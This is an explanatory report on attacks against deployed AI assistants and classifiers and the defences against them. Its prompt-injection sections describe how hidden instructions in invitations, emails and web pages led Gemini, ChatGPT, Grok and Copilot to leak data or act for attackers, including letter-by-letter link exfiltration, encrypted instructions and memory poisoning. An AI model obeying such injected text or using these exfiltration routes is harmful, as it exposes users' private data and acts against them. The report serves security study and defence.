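Google's assistant Gemini can read a user's mail, calendar and documents. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Ben Nassi, who had worked on the phantom road signs, and two colleagues tested what a stranger could do with this access. They sent the victim an email, a calendar invitation or a shared file containing instructions, then waited for the victim to ask Gemini for something routine, such as a summary of the day's appointments. In their tests, Gemini deleted calendar events, started a video call and operated the lights, windows and boiler of a flat. Gemini took some actions only after the user's next reply, even if it was just a word of thanks. This delay helped the attack avoid safeguards that monitored the step in which Gemini read the invitation.

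The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. That figure reflects their expert judgement of risk, not how often the attacks succeed. They rated the likelihood as "very likely" because an attacker needs only a laptop, the victim's email address, a graduate's level of skill and less than a day of preparation. After Google added defences, the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

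In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed another calendar flaw in Gemini, which Google had already fixed. When the user asked about their schedule, an instruction hidden in an invitation made Gemini summarise the user's private meetings and write the summary into a new calendar event. In many company calendars, the attacker could read that event. A filter on outward links would not have blocked the leak, because the data left through ordinary calendar sharing rather than a web link or a picture.

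### ChatGPT and the letters of an address

ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail. In 2025, the security company Radware found that an email could make ChatGPT's research agent collect personal data from the inbox, add it to a web address and open that address. OpenAI responded by forbidding the agent to add anything to an address it had been given.

Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, worked within this rule. According to a summary of Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the attack gave the agent one address for each letter and digit. The agent spelled out the private text by opening the right addresses in order, and the attacker's server recorded the sequence. Each visit to one of the 36 addresses can convey up to $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$ bits, even though the agent never writes an address itself.

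Radware reported this flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The agent can no longer open a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly. The earlier fix restricted how the agent built addresses, and this one also restricts which addresses an email can give it to choose from.

### The August 2026 reports on Grok and Copilot

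Some detectors look for suspicious wording in a web page before the model reads it. The company Adversa AI got around such detectors in Grok, xAI's assistant, by encrypting the instructions hidden in a page. Grok could run code, and text on the page led it to decrypt the instructions itself. They then appeared as output from Grok's own tool, which the model treated as more reliable than text from the page. In Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), a user asked Grok to summarise a page, and the user's chat data leaked without any click or warning.

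Reports differ on how much data the attack exposed. Adversa AI says it exposed full chat histories. РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026), which relays an article in The Register, lists only the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything the user had typed in the current conversation. Adversa AI reported the flaw on 3 June, and the attack still worked on 19 August. xAI had confirmed receiving the report but had given no date for a fix. The researchers published the method but not the working text.

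They also tried it on Gemini, which then produced content it normally refuses to write. The attack could not steal data in the same way because Gemini's code tool had no direct access to outside websites. Their success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer, but Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, notes that Google had not fully fixed the vulnerability.

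The Copilot flaw reported the same week affected a different product from EchoLeak. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) identifies the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis, which found the flaw, identifies it as Copilot Personal in *CoSnitch* (2026), and Microsoft lists it as Copilot Web. The victim had to click a link to the genuine Copilot site. The link contained the attacker's request, which Copilot carried out as though the user had typed it, with access to any mail and files the user had connected. This part of the attack was not an indirect injection, because the Copilot site presented the attacker's words as the user's.

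When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page prepared by an attacker, the page could write an instruction into Copilot's long-term memory. The instruction affected later conversations until the user found and deleted it; changing a password did not remove it. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025 and gives 18 August 2026 as the date of the patch. In a notice published that day, Microsoft said the problem was already fully mitigated and had not been exploited.

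In another talk that month, at the Black Hat conference, the company Rubrik presented ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with hidden instructions in a document the victim uploaded. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* (2026) explains that Copilot's code tool had no internet connection, but the machine underneath it did. An ordinary software flaw let the attack break out to that machine and open a two-way channel, through which the attacker could question the victim's Copilot.

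| Product and flaw | Reported to the vendor | Repaired | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| Gemini, invitations and shared files | February 2025 | Defences added by August 2025 | August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | September 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Gemini, private meetings | – | Before publication | January 2026 |
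| Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatMate | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| Copilot Personal, CoSnitch | December 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Grok, encrypted instructions | June 2026 | Still working on 19 August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, ReLeak | July and August 2026 | September to November 2026 | December 2026 |

Researchers found all of these flaws, and the reports on them name no victims. The table is therefore better evidence of how long weaknesses stayed open than of how often criminals used them.

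### Marking and detecting outside text

The simplest defence is to show the model which text came from outside. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed several ways to do this in 2024, which they called spotlighting. In one, the software replaces every space in the outside text with an unusual character, and the model has standing instructions never to obey text marked this way. An attacker gains nothing by faking a marker for the end of the outside text, because the unusual character appears between all the words. In their tests, spotlighting reduced the success rate of injections from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on the assistant's ordinary work.

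The mark gives the model better information about where each word came from, but it still depends on the model to act on that information. These tests did not include attacks designed to overcome the mark.

A detector is a separate model that classifies a text as safe or as an injection before the assistant processes it. Because injections are rare, even an accurate detector can block far more harmless texts than attacks. Suppose a company receives a million emails a day, ten of which contain an injection. A detector that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless emails will block about ten attacks and 1,000 harmless emails a day.

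EchoLeak used language that the detector classified as ordinary business mail. The attack on Grok used encrypted text, which detectors could not analyze without decrypting it. Better training on suspicious phrases would not have helped, but scanning the code tool's output as well as the original page might have. Adversa AI recommends tracking where text came from through steps like decryption, because otherwise a stranger's decrypted text looks like the assistant's own.

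### Training the model and asking the user

Developers can also train the assistant itself to resist injections, a form of adversarial training. OpenAI did this for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which can click and type on web pages for its user. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes how the company built an automated attacker from another language model. The attacker proposes an injection, sees in a simulator how the agent would react, including its reasoning, then revises the text and tries again. Reinforcement learning improves the attacker over time by rewarding its successes. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that still work.

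One attack from this process put an email in the user's inbox that instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent found the email and sent the letter on the user's behalf. After the update, the agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do.

OpenAI's attacker may find weaknesses before most outsiders do because it has access to the agent's reasoning. But training covers only the kinds of attack the attacker has found, and the repaired example does not show how many other kinds still work. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*.

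Asking the user to confirm works best for rare actions with an obvious meaning. Almost anyone would stop an assistant from sending a resignation letter they didn't expect. Confirmation is less useful if the assistant asks dozens of times a day, since people will start to approve requests without reading them. In EchoLeak, the software didn't ask for confirmation because displaying a picture didn't count as an action.

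### Results against an attacker who adapts

Most of these defences looked good in tests with a fixed set of injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against injections and jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get past a model's rules. The twelve included spotlighting, several detectors and models trained to resist injections. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new paper's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

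The researchers adapted each attack to the defence it faced. Their automated attacks all used a similar loop, which generated candidate texts, scored how close each one came to success, and used the best to write the next batch. This resembles the query attacks on Cloud Vision, except that a language model can suggest the changes. The researchers also held a contest with about 500 people and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants defeated all the defences they faced.

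These conditions favoured the attackers, who could try many times and learn from the results. An outsider who emails a company normally can't see what its assistant did with the message, but attackers can subscribe to the same assistant and test messages on their own account. The vendor may notice thousands of strange tests, but probably not a few dozen. The twelve defences may therefore still stop careless attackers, but their original test results are weak evidence that they would stop a determined one.

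### How success depends on the number of attempts

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts. The company Gray Swan tested leading models with particularly strong attacks, and Anthropic published the results in November 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4.5. An attack counted as successful if at least one of the allowed attempts worked.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
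|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 also show that attempts are not independent. If each one had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be $1-0.953^{10} \approx 38\%$ after ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but more than 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that some goals were easy to reach while nearly every attack in the collection failed on others. New attacks written for those harder goals might succeed more often.

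An independent test would be better evidence than figures that a developer chose to publish with its own model. Gray Swan's 2025 public contest, supported by the UK's AI Security Institute, comes closer to such a test. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break rules, and more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. Even at that rate, most agents broke most of the rules being tested within 10 to 100 attempts. The contest included direct attacks by users as well as instructions in outside content.

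Success rates also depend on the setting. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer by looking at the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a more restricted coding environment, no attempts succeeded. Newer versions of all these models have since been released, so the rates describe products of late 2025 and early 2026.

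An attacker can easily repeat an attempt by email. At a success rate of 4.7%, sending one message to each of 100 employees would produce about five successes, assuming every assistant reads the message. A company therefore can't rely on a model that resists 95% of attempts if one leaked inbox is enough to do serious damage.

### Closing the exits

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison attributes data theft to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Access to private data and outside text makes an assistant useful for office work, so vendors often try to remove the way to send data out.

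Adversa AI's results illustrate the benefit of blocking outbound data. The same method of hiding instructions worked on both Grok and Gemini, but only Grok's code tool allowed the data to be sent out. Such a block does not depend on how cleverly the attacker writes, as long as software outside the model enforces it.

A defence that stops data from leaving has to cover every route at all times. In SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft patched on 4 June 2026, the software turned dangerous picture links in an answer into harmless text, but only after the model had finished writing. Security.NL's *Microsoft 365 Copilot-lek maakte via één click diefstal e-mails mogelijk* explains that the browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, and so had already requested the picture. The request went through Bing, which Copilot trusted. The victim had to open a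 prepared search link first, so the flaw scored only 6.5 out of 10 for severity, although The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated it critical.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode limits outside connections and disables some features so that an injection has fewer ways to send data out. Injections can still influence the answers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) reports that Check Point researchers found a way around the mode, that OpenAI told them on 18 September it had repaired the flaw, and that the bypass became public in November 2026.

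Stopping an assistant from sending data out also does not prevent harm inside the account. The assistant may still delete appointments, open a window or give its user a false summary.

### Separating the plan from the data

A more thorough approach is to decide what the assistant will do before it reads anything from outside. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL on this principle and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

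Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Maria the address of the restaurant that Tom recommended. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds Tom's email, extracts the restaurant's address, looks up Maria in the contacts, and sends her the address. Ordinary software then runs the program. To extract the address, the software gives Tom's email to another language model, which has no tools and can only return text.

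If Tom's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the second model may well be fooled. But it can't forward anything, and the program contains no step that looks for passwords. At worst, the model returns the wrong text, and Maria might receive a strange message instead of an address.

There is still a risk when the assistant takes a value from outside text. If the user had asked the assistant to send a contract to the address in Tom's email, an attacker could have changed the address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every action, the software checks these records against a policy. It might send the contract to an address from the user's contacts but stop, or ask the user, if the address came from an email. The language models play no part in this check, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the injected text.

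On AgentDojo, a test with simulated mail, banking, travel and office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while guaranteeing that the policies would hold, according to the revised paper. An undefended system completed 84%. That loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. CaMeL also uses more computing power, and somebody has to write the policies. CaMeL was not among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, so their results are not evidence for or against its guarantee.

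CaMeL could interrupt EchoLeak when private data enters a web address that the attacker supplied. For this to work, the vendor's policy would have to treat displaying an answer as sending data out whenever the answer can load a picture. A policy that covered only obvious actions, such as sending mail, would not stop the leak.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that what the assistant says is true. If an email claims that a meeting has moved to Friday, the second model will report Friday, and the user may miss the meeting. CaMeL also has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant reads. A user who asks the assistant to do everything on a colleague's checklist wants outside text to determine the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The vendor then has to refuse the task, ask the user to approve each step, or give the checklist some authority and accept part of the risk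 again.

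## Which defences have held up across products

CaMeL protects an assistant without making its language models any harder to fool. Most research on evasion has instead tried to improve the model itself, but few of the resulting defences have lasted, with adversarial training the main exception. Many only made the gradient useless to the attacker, and Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) note in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that attackers can get around this with little effort.

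### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the most damaging version that an attacker could make within a budget. With $J$ for the cost that training tries to reduce, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In the maximum inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without moving any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. In the minimum outside, the developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the average of these worst-case losses low.

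A linear model shows what adversarial training does. An attack that changes each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can move the model's score by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights. Suppose model A gets a picture right by a margin of 0.8 and its absolute weights sum to 100, while model B has a margin of 0.5 and its absolute weights sum to 30. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the attack can move A's score by 1.0 and B's by 0.3, so only B still gets the picture right. Adversarial training therefore favours B, although ordinary training would favour A for its larger margin. B's smaller margin may also help explain why robust models tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

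Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent, often with ten steps per picture. The model learns to resist the attacks that this search finds, but there is no proof that it resists others. Researchers therefore measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This figure is an upper bound, since a better attack could only lower it.

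The most common test lets an attacker change each pixel value in CIFAR-10's tiny photographs by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The most robust model, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), labels 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.6% without an attack. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of unattacked pictures correctly. The defended model thus makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unattacked pictures and still mislabels about a quarter of attacked ones.

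Some of that gap comes from differences in design. On average, the 98 models trail the best ordinary model by 12.0 percentage points but trail ordinary models of the same or a similar design by 7.6. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, Amini and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 62.12%.

Amini and colleagues started with a model that had reached 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). They kept its weights unchanged and added a filter inside the network. When an internal feature is close to its training-set average, the filter outputs that average, which removes small changes. This also makes the gradient zero in that range, which can hinder an attack without making the model more robust. One of AutoAttack's four methods doesn't use gradients, so zero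 gradients are less likely to explain the result.

### What robustness costs to train

With the ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues also generated hundreds of millions of artificial pictures, because CIFAR-10 contains far fewer than they needed. Training their best model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. At the processor speed they assume elsewhere in the paper, that is about four weeks on one high-end graphics processor, which a large company can easily afford. But CIFAR-10 pictures have only 32 × 32 pixels, and a picture for Inception V3 contains 87 times as many values.

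Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that more computing power helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Over the previous six years, the record for accuracy under attack had risen from 44% to 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations with current methods, or 3,000 years on 25,000 processors.

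People may get only 90% because some attacks change what the picture shows. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the model and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Some convincingly showed something else. The small pixel budget was supposed to keep the right answer the same, but on such tiny pictures it doesn't always do so. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small panel, but even with their exclusions the model is wrong on about one attacked picture in five.

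### What a smoothing certificate covers

Randomised smoothing offers a proof. The provider adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most frequent label. If $f$ is the original model, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The label-only attack on Inception V3 also counted labels over noisy copies, but to find its way to a wrong answer.

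Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ returns the same label for every input within a distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof works because moving the picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the new cloud overlaps with the old one. If the picture moves by a distance $r$, the winning label keeps a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$. This holds for any $f$, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28, so at least 68% of the noisy copies still get the same label after a move of 0.2. The bound falls to 50% at a distance of 0.32,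 where the guarantee ends.

The certificate guarantees that the label for one particular input will stay the same under any change within the certified radius, but that label may already be wrong. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a provider who certifies $g$ but runs $f$ to save time gets no protection from it.

The provider has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, and the sample size limits the radius. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the provider can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 in the example above. A larger radius requires more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise hides details that the model needs.

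These distances are small. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.32 allows every value to change by about 1.5/255. Changing every value by 8/255 would move the picture a distance of 1.74. A monotone malware classifier's guarantee is more useful to a vendor because it covers any amount of padding, a method that attackers use.

### A mask, a new logo and a projected sign

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing both protect against small changes to a given picture, but a sticker can make much larger ones. For example, a sticker might cover 5 × 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture and change each of the 75 colour values there by half its range. Each value then changes by about 16 times the adversarial training budget of 8/255. The picture as a whole moves a Euclidean distance of 4.3, more than 13 times the radius of 0.32 certified by randomised smoothing.

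Adversarial training is less effective at larger perturbation budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests on a small network in which robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. A model that resists one kind of change may also be vulnerable to another. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths and found that worst-case robustness fell below random guessing.

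The attacks on several of the products in earlier sections don't fit any pixel budget. A phisher may draw a new logo instead of slightly altering a known page. A projected stop sign looks like a stop sign, so a smoothed classifier might certify the label "stop sign" with a large radius, and the car would still brake for the projection. A more robust face model may more reliably match a thief in a good silicone mask to the victim.

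Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that no known defence offers any guarantee against the attacks most likely to hit deployed systems. Monotone classifiers and CaMeL are partial exceptions, but each covers a narrow set of attacks on one type of product.

### Faults between the models

Evtimov and colleagues did this work at Microsoft Research, where they had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They don't name the products or count the faults, so their paper is an experienced team's account rather than a measurement. But few other researchers have described such systems from the inside.

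Weaknesses often arose in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. For example, suppose a bank averages a face-match score and a liveness score and accepts anyone above 0.5. A replayed video scores 0.98 for the match and 0.10 for liveness. Both scores are correct, but they average 0.54, so the bank lets the thief in. The bank could fix this by requiring each score to pass its own threshold.

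Models also pass data to each other. If one fails to stop an invalid input, the next receives something unlike anything in its training data and behaves unpredictably. An attacker may then learn more about the system from that model's strange outputs.

The researchers seldom succeeded at their first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. They therefore recommend that a system stop processing inputs and revealing answers after several suspicious inputs, and cite the monitor that Chen and colleagues proposed for cloud services. Feng and colleagues later showed that rejections can guide an attacker, so a lockout should reveal as little as possible.

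Physical attacks also gave inconsistent results on video. The model's output for an altered object came close to the attacker's goal in some frames and missed it completely in others. A product could treat such flickering as a sign of attack, but low sun or a passing lorry can also interrupt the view of a real sign, so a car that reacted strongly to every flicker would raise many false alarms. The output for a clear projected image may not flicker at all while the image is on display.

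Evtimov and colleagues also recommend inputs that are hard to forge, such as a picture from the product's own camera instead of an uploaded file. Depth sensors make forgery harder still, as does combining different types of sensor. Windows Hello now combines colour and infrared cameras in this way.

All these measures follow a principle of computer security called the work factor, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. The defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, and accepts that a determined enough attacker may still succeed.

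### How strong an attacker should a defence have to face?

Researchers usually test a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it and can query the model without limit. Eykholt and colleagues think this standard has held back practical defences. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolkit either filter the model's inputs or change the model, and none uses other parts of the system. They also argue that papers on attacks get through peer review more easily.

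One attack targets a model that looks for hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. It assumes that the attacker is a nurse or doctor who has obtained the detection model and knows much of the hospital's access log. Even the version with partial knowledge requires about 24,700 log entries from a single week, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in that time. Someone with enough access to get the rest could probably bypass the detector.

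The argument is convincing for a product with several layers of defence, like Facebook's, but weaker for one that attackers can test in private, like Cylance's. A vendor can reasonably count query limits and account checks as part of its defence, provided it has considered how an attacker might avoid them.

### Why a model is slow to patch

Fixing a flaw in a learned model may require retraining it, whereas a vendor can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. The retrained model can also disrupt the code that uses its outputs.

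In face matching, for example, a bank stores a vector for each customer. A retrained network may produce quite different vectors for the same faces, which would make comparisons between new and old vectors meaningless. Unless the bank kept the original pictures, it has to run the old network alongside the new one until customers enrol again. Retraining can cause trouble even when the model outputs only a single score. If the old model gave genuine customers about 0.95 and the new one gives them 0.85, the old threshold of 0.9 will reject most of them.

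Evtimov and colleagues saw this problem in systems that process stored model outputs. Until a new model version had produced enough data, engineers had to keep old versions running and couldn't adapt the downstream code. Known weaknesses in a model could therefore remain unfixed for a long time.

### Replaceable guards

Evtimov and colleagues propose leaving the main model unchanged and putting a set of separate defences in front of it. If a new attack appears, the vendor adds or replaces a defence, and downstream code still receives the outputs it expects. They found this easier to scale and adapt than adversarial training, which changes the main model.

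Several products already protect a model with a separate check. A liveness check guards a face matcher, and Microsoft's injection detector guards Copilot. BlackBerry added tamper checks before Cylance's scoring stage, although it also changed the model.

A guard is safer if it can only reject inputs, because it then can't overturn the main model's correct rejections. Cylance's list of trusted programs didn't have this restriction.

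Many guards are learned models too, and Evtimov and colleagues found that the methods for keeping out invalid inputs were less robust than the models they protected. One reason was a lack of data. Standard image datasets don't distinguish real objects from printed or projected ones, so a detector trained on them isn't taught to tell the two apart. For speech, the standard dataset for detecting fake recordings had 18,000 utterances, compared with more than 65,000 in a dataset for recognising commands.

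An attacker who knows about the guard needs an input that fools both models. If $J_f$ measures how far the main model is from giving the attacker's answer and $J_h$ how far the guard is from accepting the input, the attacker can minimise

$$J_f(x')+\lambda J_h(x'),$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much effort goes into the guard. This is harder than fooling one model, because a change that helps with one may hurt with the other. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues considered it an open question how much harder. For language models, the answer since then has been discouraging. Several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were detectors of this kind, and attacks adapted to them usually succeeded.

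Some guards can be fixed rules rather than learned models, such as a block on outside connections or a list of trusted cameras. These rules can also contain mistakes, but engineers can usually correct them without retraining anything. They work best when the vendor can state exactly what to forbid. Nobody has written a simple rule for recognising a projected image of a pedestrian, so a car still needs a learned guard or another sensor.

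### Reporting a model's mistake

A vendor can fix a weakness only if it knows about the weakness and accepts that it is a problem. In March 2020, CERT/CC, the coordination centre that had warned about Cylance, published a vulnerability note covering all neural networks trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC described the weakness as a flaw in the algorithm and warned that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it, using between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

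CERT/CC named no affected vendors in its note and notified none, because the note didn't concern a particular product. It knew of no practical fix, but recommended adversarial training and testing, along with the usual layers of software protection. It also warned that hiding the gradient or preprocessing the input fails against an attacker who expects it.

The note's formal statement, that an attacker can change the label by altering the input by less than an arbitrary limit, is too strong if taken literally. A network with a continuous score keeps the same label under a small enough change unless the input lies exactly on the boundary between two labels. The warning is much sounder as practical advice, since even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on a quarter of attacked pictures.

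A general warning also doesn't fit easily into a system built around products and patches. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), a thought experiment by members of the same centre, explores what would happen if flaws in learned models received identifiers like those for other software. Some of these flaws already have identifiers, as the Proofpoint case shows.

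Vendors decide by their own rules which reports get attention. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, a wrong classification qualifies if an attacker can reliably trigger it in a security control and use it for harm or gain, but not if it has no plausible route to harm. Google (2023) had published this rule in a blog post. A dependable way to get malicious mail past Gmail should therefore count, while a photograph of skiers labelled "dog" probably would not. Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337.

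In October 2025, Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for AI products. SecurityWeek reports that the highest rewards are $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Content problems such as invented facts remain ineligible, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Microsoft rates severity by what the attacker gains. An adversarial example is "critical" if it exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf without the victim doing anything, and "important" if the victim has to do something, such as click a link. If it only affects the model's output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

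This works well for an assistant that leaks mail, but less well for a security product whose output is the protection. A companion guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) classes undetected malicious examples as perturbation attacks. Yet malware that Defender labels harmless may not steal anything until it runs, so the wrong label would be a content issue on a strict reading of the severity table. Microsoft reserves the right to classify cases that the table doesn't cover.

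The two companies also differ on copied models. Google accepts a report only if the researcher extracts the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Microsoft gives its highest rating to a functionally equivalent copy of a confidential model, even one made only from the model's answers. Under these rules, Google would reject a surrogate like the one Pearce and Landers built to copy Proofpoint's model, but Microsoft might rate it as critical if it were close enough to the original.

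*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI in their policies. The study gives an 80% acceptance rate for reports of adversarial examples. That rate can only apply to companies that mention AI, so at most about 38 of the 264 explicitly accept such reports. The sample came from market lists of AI products, so it provides little evidence about banks or carmakers.

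### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err, and these measures must suit the circumstances and risks. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy under attack or prescribe adversarial training, so a provider could rely partly on guards, access limits and monitoring.

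The duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a change that Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, also lists in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

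Even then, Article 15(5) will not directly cover most of the products in the earlier sections. Spam filters, antivirus software and general office assistants are not normally high-risk under the Act. Annex III excludes biometric systems used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a bank's face login. Cars come under separate type-approval rules, which the EU would have to amend to take the Act's requirements into account. The duty will apply more directly to software that ranks job applications, where an applicant might add hidden keywords to a CV much as spammers add good words to an advertisement.

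## How the cases compare, and when a more robust model pays

To match its defences to its risks, a company needs to know what attacks cost, what they achieve and how often they happen. The table gives one main example from each of the six kinds of product. A case counts as a demonstration if researchers made a real product fail, as a disclosed vulnerability if it also has an official notice or identifier, and as a confirmed crime if it led to a conviction.

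| Product and status | Attacker's access | Effort | Gain | Known malicious use | Part that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision (demonstration) | Scores for the top labels | About 20,000 queries, by a later estimate | A wrong label | None reported | The model | None reported |
| Tesla with a Mobileye camera (demonstration) | A road sign | 18 months of research, then a piece of tape | A wrong speed limit | None reported | The model | None announced for existing cars |
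| CylancePROTECT (disclosed vulnerability) | The installed product, including the model | Reverse engineering, then the same text for every file | Malware that passes as harmless | None reported | The model | Tamper checks, fewer features, an altered model |
| Proofpoint Email Protection (disclosed vulnerability) | Scores in returned mail | Many test messages and a surrogate | Better scores for malicious mail | None reported | The header that revealed the scores, then the model | Settings that hide the scores |
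| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak (disclosed vulnerability) | An employee's email address | One carefully worded email | Private company data | Microsoft found none | The injection detector, the model and the link filter | Stricter filtering of links and pictures |
| Shanghai tax platform (confirmed crime) | A phone with a replaced camera signal | Bought photographs, then animated them | Fees for false invoices | Two convictions | The check for a live face | None reported |

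The criminals in the last row needed the least machine learning. They computed no gradients and trained no surrogate model. The attack on Cloud Vision used the most mathematics but produced only a wrong label.

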